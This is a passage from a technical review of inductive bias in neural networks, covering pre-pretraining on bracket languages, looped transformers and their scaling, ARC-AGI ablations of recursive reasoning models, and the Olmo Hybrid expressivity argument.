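Abnar and colleagues found a similar effect in language models that had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". A transformer trained alone had a perplexity of 57.5 and chose correctly 91.9% of the time, averaged over groups of sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns. A transformer taught by a small LSTM had worse perplexity (59.1) but higher accuracy (93.2%), so the improvement did not come from better prediction of text in general. A transformer taught by another of its own kind was correct 89.6% of the time, less often than the one trained alone.

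### Training on brackets before text

The initial weights can also come from earlier training on a different kind of data. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, first trained transformers on strings from an artificial language and then on ordinary English text, with the later training identical in every case. They call the first stage pre-pretraining. The artificial languages were:

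- brackets of one type, as in ((()))
- properly nested brackets of 64 types, as in ([{}])
- brackets of 64 types that may cross, as in ([{])}
- sequences followed by an exact copy, as in 123123

Hu and colleagues expected the best language to have nested structure, as English does, and a C-RASP program, which would let a transformer learn it in a form that works at all lengths. Only the first and third languages meet both conditions. The crossing brackets worked best, as predicted. With them, a model with a billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens to reach the same loss, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion it otherwise needed.

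The copying language did not reduce the loss, and random strings increased it. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the crossing brackets, but without the rule, were less useful than the real ones, so the model must gain something from the rule itself.

The evidence for the C-RASP condition is weaker. Nested brackets of 64 types have no C-RASP program, yet they came second, ahead of single-type brackets, which have one. The single-type language has only two symbols where the others have 128, which might explain why it did worse. If so, the case for C-RASP depends on one comparison, between crossing and nested brackets.

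The grammar scores matter more than the loss for attribution. Hu and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "Only Bill would ever complain", than to an ungrammatical counterpart, such as "Even Bill would ever complain". Training on any of the four artificial languages improved this score, but training on the same amount of extra English did not. The copying language improved the grammar score without improving the loss, so at least part of the effect on grammar does not depend on fitting English better.

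The researchers also tested whether the final model still used what it had learned from brackets. After the first stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training on English, a model with only these heads did better than one with a random half or one with the other half. This suggests that English training built on the mechanisms the model had learned for brackets.

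This preference also has drawbacks. Too much training on brackets increased the later loss, and the models did worse on some types of grammatical question than models trained only on English.

### A bias that suits one task and harms another

Whether a preference helps or harms generalisation depends on the target and the shift. In the two-weight example, the penalty for unequal weights was the harmful one, but it would have led to the right answer if that answer had been the average of the two inputs.

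The looped regression models described earlier, which handled unevenly spread inputs well but did worse than untied ones on tripled inputs, illustrate this. Yang, Lee and colleagues attribute both results to a preference for simpler solutions. Looping also helped when only 3 of the 20 coefficients were nonzero. Given 40 examples, a looped model trained on such problems had an error of 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the standard transformer. But when the researchers doubled the inputs of the ordinary regression task, the looped model did only about as well as a standard transformer with four layers. Looping also restricts the class of functions the model can represent, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of preference, but the looped model did worse on scaled inputs whichever form of bias was responsible.

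In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often biases for different tasks conflict. They varied a transformer's activation function, the fixed curve that its feed-forward networks apply to each number, by replacing the standard curve, GeLU, with a line that has many adjustable bends. In some tests they also varied the softmax in attention.

The researchers first train eight models with different seeds on one task, with all eight sharing a single curve. They train each model's weights on most of the training data and the curve on a held-out part, which keeps the curve from adapting to one particular set of weights. They then freeze the curve and train new models from scratch, on the same task or another. If a curve that helps with addition makes copying harder, the two tasks need different biases.

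The experiments used eight small tasks, including addition, copying, matching parentheses and memorising a table, with six seeds each. With curves learned on the same task, models learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times faster than a tuned standard transformer, and their results varied less between seeds.

For the copying task, the model's weights were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested on sequences of 16 to 20. A learned curve improved accuracy on these longer sequences but did not solve the task. The curve was learned from sequences of up to 15 symbols, so part of its advantage may come from information about longer inputs that the standard model never received.

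Most of these gains did not carry over to other tasks. The main exceptions were closely related pairs, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reverse order. Many curves tuned for one task made a model worse than the standard transformer on another. The researchers compared models after a fixed number of steps, from 150 for memorising to 3,000 for nested arithmetic, because several models would eventually have reached 100%. The conflicts between tasks are therefore partly about learning speed, and some might disappear with longer training.

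The gains on ordinary text were much smaller. On simple children's stories, learned curves raised next-token accuracy by up to 2.4 percentage points, but by no more than 0.6 for ten of the twelve model sizes. On web text, a curve learned by a two-layer model reduced a 12-layer model's loss from 3.72 to 3.68. Curves tuned on one collection of text or code worked about equally well on the others. Replacing the softmax in attention rarely helped.

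This test does not hold the hypothesis class strictly fixed, because a small network with a different curve can compute different functions. On some tasks, the tuned models kept their accuracy at widths where the standard ones lost it, which suggests that the tuned models could also represent more with the same number of weights. The conflicts between tasks therefore reflect both preference and expressivity.

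Each curve was also tuned for a single dataset. Teney and colleagues suggest tuning one curve on several tasks at once, which would show whether the conflicts are unavoidable or only a result of specialising.

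## Judging the explanations in language models and puzzle benchmarks

Developers of large models rarely compare models that perform equally well in distribution, and they usually change several things at once. Ouro, a family of looped language models, is a typical case. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, running the whole stack of layers four times. On most benchmarks, they match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. But the ordinary models came from other developers and had different training data, so the scores alone don't show what looping contributes.

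### Storing facts and using them

Zhu and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find out. They trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters to memorise invented biographies of up to 500,000 people, which gave each person's gender, birth date, university, major and employer. From the loss on these details, they estimated that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times.

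Looping did help models use their stored knowledge. In another experiment, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out intermediate steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on expressions as long as the longest in training. Guessing would give about 4%.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⊗1) | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
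| (2⊗6) | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| (3⊗1) | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| (3⊗4) | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| (6⊗1) | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| (6⊗2) | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| (12⊗1) | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Each looped model scores higher than the ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but it also runs more layers, so extra serial steps could explain the gain. The 12-layer model is a better control because it has the same effective depth as the looped models and can represent anything they can. On the longest expressions it gets 34.8%, while the three-layer block looped four times gets 92.2%. Inductive bias must explain that difference. However, the test is in-distribution and the training budget was fixed, so the 12-layer model might catch up with more training.

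Zhu and colleagues conjecture that tying weights greatly shrinks the class of functions that training has to search. They also prove that a looped transformer can find paths in a graph using a number of loops that grows logarithmically with the longest distance, but they acknowledge that this result doesn't explain the gap in their experiments.

The storage result affects which comparisons between looped and untied models are fair. At equal parameter count, both can store the same number of facts. At equal width and depth, an untied model has up to four times the parameters of a model with four loops and can store up to four times as many facts. A benchmark that mixes recall with reasoning then favours the untied model because of its storage capacity, not its reasoning. It helps to score recall and reasoning separately, as Saunshi and colleagues did when they compared looped and untied models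 at equal perplexity.

Training compute is a third thing to match. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, point out that a model with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary one with 10.4 billion parameters. By that standard, the 8-billion-parameter models whose performance Ouro matches are too small for a fair comparison.

"Equal compute" can mean equal arithmetic or equal training time. The larger Loopie model, which runs each layer twice, does about 42% more arithmetic per token than its ordinary counterpart. Its developers call the two compute-matched because both take the same time per training step. This is possible because storing fewer layers frees memory for larger batches, which the hardware processes more efficiently. The amount of training can also change the result. A smaller Loopie model that repeated each layer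 before moving to the next initially scored slightly lower than one that repeated the whole stack. It overtook the other model after about 1.2 trillion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have favoured the design that ended up behind.

### How many parameters a loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated how much looping improves a language model's loss. All their models run 20 layers. The first two and last two layers have their own weights, and the 16 in the middle consist of one block repeated r times. After 116 training runs, the researchers fitted the formula

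L = E + A(N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

where L is the loss on held-out text, D is the number of training tokens, N_once counts the parameters used once and N_rec those in the repeated block. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

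At r = 4, the block's parameters count 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 times. The model has four layers used once and four repeated ones, so its loss is about what an ordinary model with 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 layers' worth of parameters would reach with the same tokens. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| r | Distinct layers | Layers' worth of parameters | Extra loss at equal training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
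| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 15.0 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.6 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 9.2 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and r = 4 performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

A test of OOD performance should compare models with the same ID loss, so the right baseline for this looped model is an untied model with about 580 million parameters. To match the looped model's 20 layers as well, the baseline must be about 24% narrower. At that width, the untied class no longer contains the looped one, so the argument that rules out expressivity as the explanation at equal width doesn't apply. An isoplot of two equally wide models avoids this problem.

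The exponent also depends on how the model is trained. Looped models often use truncated backpropagation, which computes gradients only for the last few loops. This saved about 30% of the training compute per token, and using the savings to train on more tokens reduced the loss, but φ fell to 0.38. Passing two parallel streams of information between loops raised it to 0.65. At r = 4, the multiplier is 1.7 when φ is 0.38 and 2.5 when φ is 0.65, so a match that works for one training method may not work for another.

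The formula describes loss, and how it relates to reasoning is unresolved. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences on math problems or reasoning primitives beyond the variation between runs. Looping was worth more on factual questions than for general loss, which is surprising if looping adds no storage. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues filled their models to capacity with 1,000 repetitions of each biography, while Schwethelm's models were probably far from full.

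### What the ARC-AGI ablations rule out

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Small looped models attracted attention by doing well on it without pretraining on text. Frontier models now score far higher, so the most useful results are ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system.

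*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared looped and untied transformers on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. Parameters and compute are relative to a two-layer model of width 256, and accuracy is the percentage of puzzles solved with one answer.

| Layers | Loops | Width | Parameters | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 5.1 |
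| 2 | 8 | 512 | 2 | 16 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 512 | 4 | 32 | 40.0 |
| 32 | 1 | 512 | 32 | 32 | 23.8 |
| 64 | 1 | 256 | 32 | 32 | 18.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 0.0 |

The four-layer block looped eight times has the same width, effective depth and compute as the 32-layer model, so neither expressivity nor compute explains the looped model's 16-point lead. This supports the paper's claim that the gain comes from a recurrent inductive bias.

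The size of that bias is less certain. The 16-layer model of width 1,024 solved no puzzles when allowed one answer each, while an eight-layer model of width 768 solved 10.6%. This suggests that some of the large untied models trained badly. A lower learning rate might have helped, as it did for Sesodia and colleagues' untied model.

Gao and colleagues also credit nonlinearity. Their full model, which includes a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, solved 53.8%. Removing the convolution reduced this to 45.3%. Also replacing the feed-forward network's gate, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input, with a simpler function reduced it to 29.8%, and removing the softmax from attention as well reduced it to 2.0%. Every version still loops, so the loop alone can't explain the full model's performance. But each change affects both the functions the network can compute and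 how easily it trains, so the results don't establish that expressivity is the reason. In another test, a different optimiser reached the same final accuracy in about half the steps, so the final score was not very sensitive to training speed.

An earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has 27 million parameters and two connected modules, one for slow planning and one for fast detailed work. An outer loop feeds the model's output back in to be refined. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without any tuning, reduced accuracy by only about 5 points. This rules out the hierarchy as the main cause of HRM's performance.

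The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the one-pass score. ARC Prize then varied training and test passes separately. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a model that used one pass for both. The two models use the same computation at test time, so extra serial steps during the test can't explain the gain. Training with more passes must have led to better weights, although it also used more training computation.

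*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's modules with one small network. The tested model solved 38.3% of puzzles after one recursion step and 40.5% after four, and two more steps added nothing. Long computation at test time therefore contributes little to its score.

Other parts of the procedure contribute much more. TRM answers 1,000 rotated, mirrored or recoloured versions of each puzzle and takes a vote. A single answer to the original puzzle was right 29.3% of the time, compared with 40.0% after voting. Voting alone could therefore explain a gap of over 10 points between two systems if only one of them votes. For HRM, the altered versions mattered more in training than in the vote. ARC Prize found that 300 versions of each puzzle were nearly as good as the 1,000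 in the original work, and that 30 came within 4% of the best result.

Both models also rely on puzzle identifiers. HRM receives only the new input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle and the alteration. It isn't given the example pairs at test time, so it has to learn each puzzle's rule during training, from examples of the same puzzles it is later tested on. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or wrong label, its accuracy fell to zero. This follows from the design, because the model has no other way to identify which rule to apply. The result rules out the explanation that these models work out unfamiliar rules at test time.

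ARC Prize also trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles. With two answers allowed, accuracy fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance did not depend on training on the other puzzles. For these models, ARC-AGI mainly tests applying a known rule to a new grid, which is closer to in-distribution generalisation than the benchmark's purpose suggests.

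### A controlled comparison of recursive models

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained these systems on the same data and added tests with clearer distribution shifts. In one test, the model receives the numbers and result of an arithmetic expression and has to fill in the operators. The results were at most 101 in training and ranged from 102 to 201 in the OOD test.

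| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recursive transformer | 78.5 | 7.5 |
| HRM | 92.0 | 13.8 |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 95.6 | 28.5 |
| TRM | 98.8 | 36.2 |
| New model | 96.3 | 71.2 |

The new model combines several changes, but one ablation varied only which steps passed gradients back in training. The model runs four outer cycles of two inner steps each. Passing gradients through both inner steps of the last two cycles gave the 71.2% OOD accuracy in the table. Passing them through only the last inner step of the last three cycles gave higher ID accuracy, 99.6%, but only 17.9% OOD. The data, architecture, forward computation and seed were identical, so this rules out expressivity, serial steps and ID fit as reasons for the 53-point gap. More seeds would strengthen the evidence, since the researchers ran each of the eight settings once and chose the best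 by its OOD score.

The same work shows that ordinary training details could distort a comparison of architectures. Splitting a batch of 8,192 examples into four parts and adding up their gradients should give nearly the same update as processing the whole batch at once. On Conway's Game of Life, where a model predicts how a grid of cells evolves, splitting the batch reduced OOD accuracy from 63.2% to 37.7%. The gradients also became much larger, but the cause is unclear.

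Shakhvalieva and colleagues confirm that HRM's hierarchy is unnecessary. At equal parameter count, separate modules were slightly better on some tasks and shared modules on others. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail a puzzle with only one unknown cell. They attribute this to its state not settling at a fixed point. A lack of serial steps can't be the reason, because such a puzzle needs almost no computation.

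### The Expressivity Thesis

*Olmo Hybrid* makes the strongest case for more expressive models. It defends the Expressivity Thesis, which holds that an architecture should be able to represent as many realistic problems as possible, provided it remains trainable and can scale to large training runs. On this view, designers should then trust the optimiser to choose well among the available functions. The argument relies partly on Wilson's case for combining large function classes with a preference for simple solutions.

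The model that motivates this argument alternates between three Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues and one attention layer. Recurrent layers such as Gated DeltaNet can track a changing state but have limited memory, while attention can look up any earlier token but handles long chains of updates poorly. State-based recall requires both abilities. Suppose the stored bits are 0, 1, 1, 0, and the variables a and c point to positions 2 and 4. If the program swaps a and c, the bit that a points to changes from 1 to 0. In the full task, the list of bits and the sequence of swaps can both be very long.

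The paper proves that a hybrid model can solve this at any length by tracking the swaps with its recurrent layers and looking up the bit with attention. A purely recurrent model can't, because the bits don't fit in its state, and a fixed-depth transformer can't if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. With enough blank tokens as working space, hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹, because they can solve the five-ball problem described earlier.

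Trained models followed the same pattern. The transformer did well at recall but poorly at tracking long sequences of swaps, and the recurrent model did the reverse. The hybrid was nearly perfect on both tasks and on their combination. Without negative eigenvalues, it fell to 57% accuracy on the hardest combined problems, where guessing gives about 50%. There is good evidence that greater expressivity helps on these tasks.

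The pretraining experiment replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and kept most other settings the same. The resulting hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. On a test with 64,000 tokens of context, the hybrid scored 76.9% and the transformer 70.9% when both used the same method of extending the context. The hybrid scored 85.0% with a different method, so the architecture accounts for at most 6 points of that 14-point gain over the transformer. After further training on long reasoning traces, the hybrid was better on knowledge questions but slightly worse on competition mathematics.

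Smaller experiments, with models of up to about a billion parameters, measured how loss falls with more data. The formula fitted to the results contains a term B/D^0.22, where D is the number of training tokens. The fitted B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, so the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times as many tokens to make this term equally small.

### From expressivity to better scaling

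It isn't obvious why the ability to track swaps should improve predictions of ordinary text. *Olmo Hybrid* explains this by treating language modelling as a large collection of separate tasks, a few common and most rare. A model learns a task after seeing enough relevant tokens. If its architecture can express the task, it needs T of them. Otherwise it has to approximate the task with something like a large lookup table, which needs a larger number, T′. If learning a task reduces the loss equally in both cases, and a share ε of tasks is inexpressible, then

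B ∝ (1 − ε)T^0.22 + εT′^0.22

For example, if inexpressible tasks need 100 times as many tokens, reducing their share from 10% to 5% lowers B by about 7%, which cuts the number of tokens needed to reach a given value of B/D^0.22 by about 30%. A modest gain in expressivity could save a lot of data. But this benefit follows from the assumption that inexpressible tasks take more data, so the theory shows that the explanation is consistent, not that it is true.

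One of the paper's own ablations suggests that the ability that made the difference on the synthetic tasks does not cause the better scaling. Hybrids without negative eigenvalues failed at long state tracking, yet at a billion parameters they predicted benchmark text slightly better than hybrids with them (0.667 versus 0.669 bits per byte, where lower is better). The transformer scored 0.682. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage, such as more stable training, or may be more expressive than transformers even without negative eigenvalues. Hybrids with Mamba-2 layers, which are less expressive, did scale worse, but those layers also differ from Gated DeltaNet in other ways.

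### Where the thesis conflicts with the evidence for restriction

The thesis treats a network as trainable if it is differentiable and signals can pass through its layers. Many of the failures described earlier occurred in networks that meet this standard. Howe's recurrent network could represent the right rule but kept it only after a component was removed, and the CoT model of Yang and colleagues learned planted shortcuts that a model with a narrower view could not use. In these cases, restricting what the network could learn gave better OOD results than leaving the choice to the optimiser.

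In other respects the two sides address different questions. *Olmo Hybrid* tests which architecture learns most from a huge, varied text corpus. The experiments on restriction test which of several functions that fit the training data a model will use outside that data. The thesis is also right whenever the smaller class lacks coverage. For example, a recurrent model whose state is a single number cannot compute parity without negative multipliers.

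A direct test would compare hybrids and transformers on OOD tasks at equal loss. In the pretraining run, the hybrid matched the transformer's MMLU score after 51% of the tokens but needed 65% to match its loss, so at equal loss it was probably ahead on MMLU. That would mean lower loss does not fully explain its advantage. However, this comparison uses one run of each model, and MMLU is not a controlled distribution shift.
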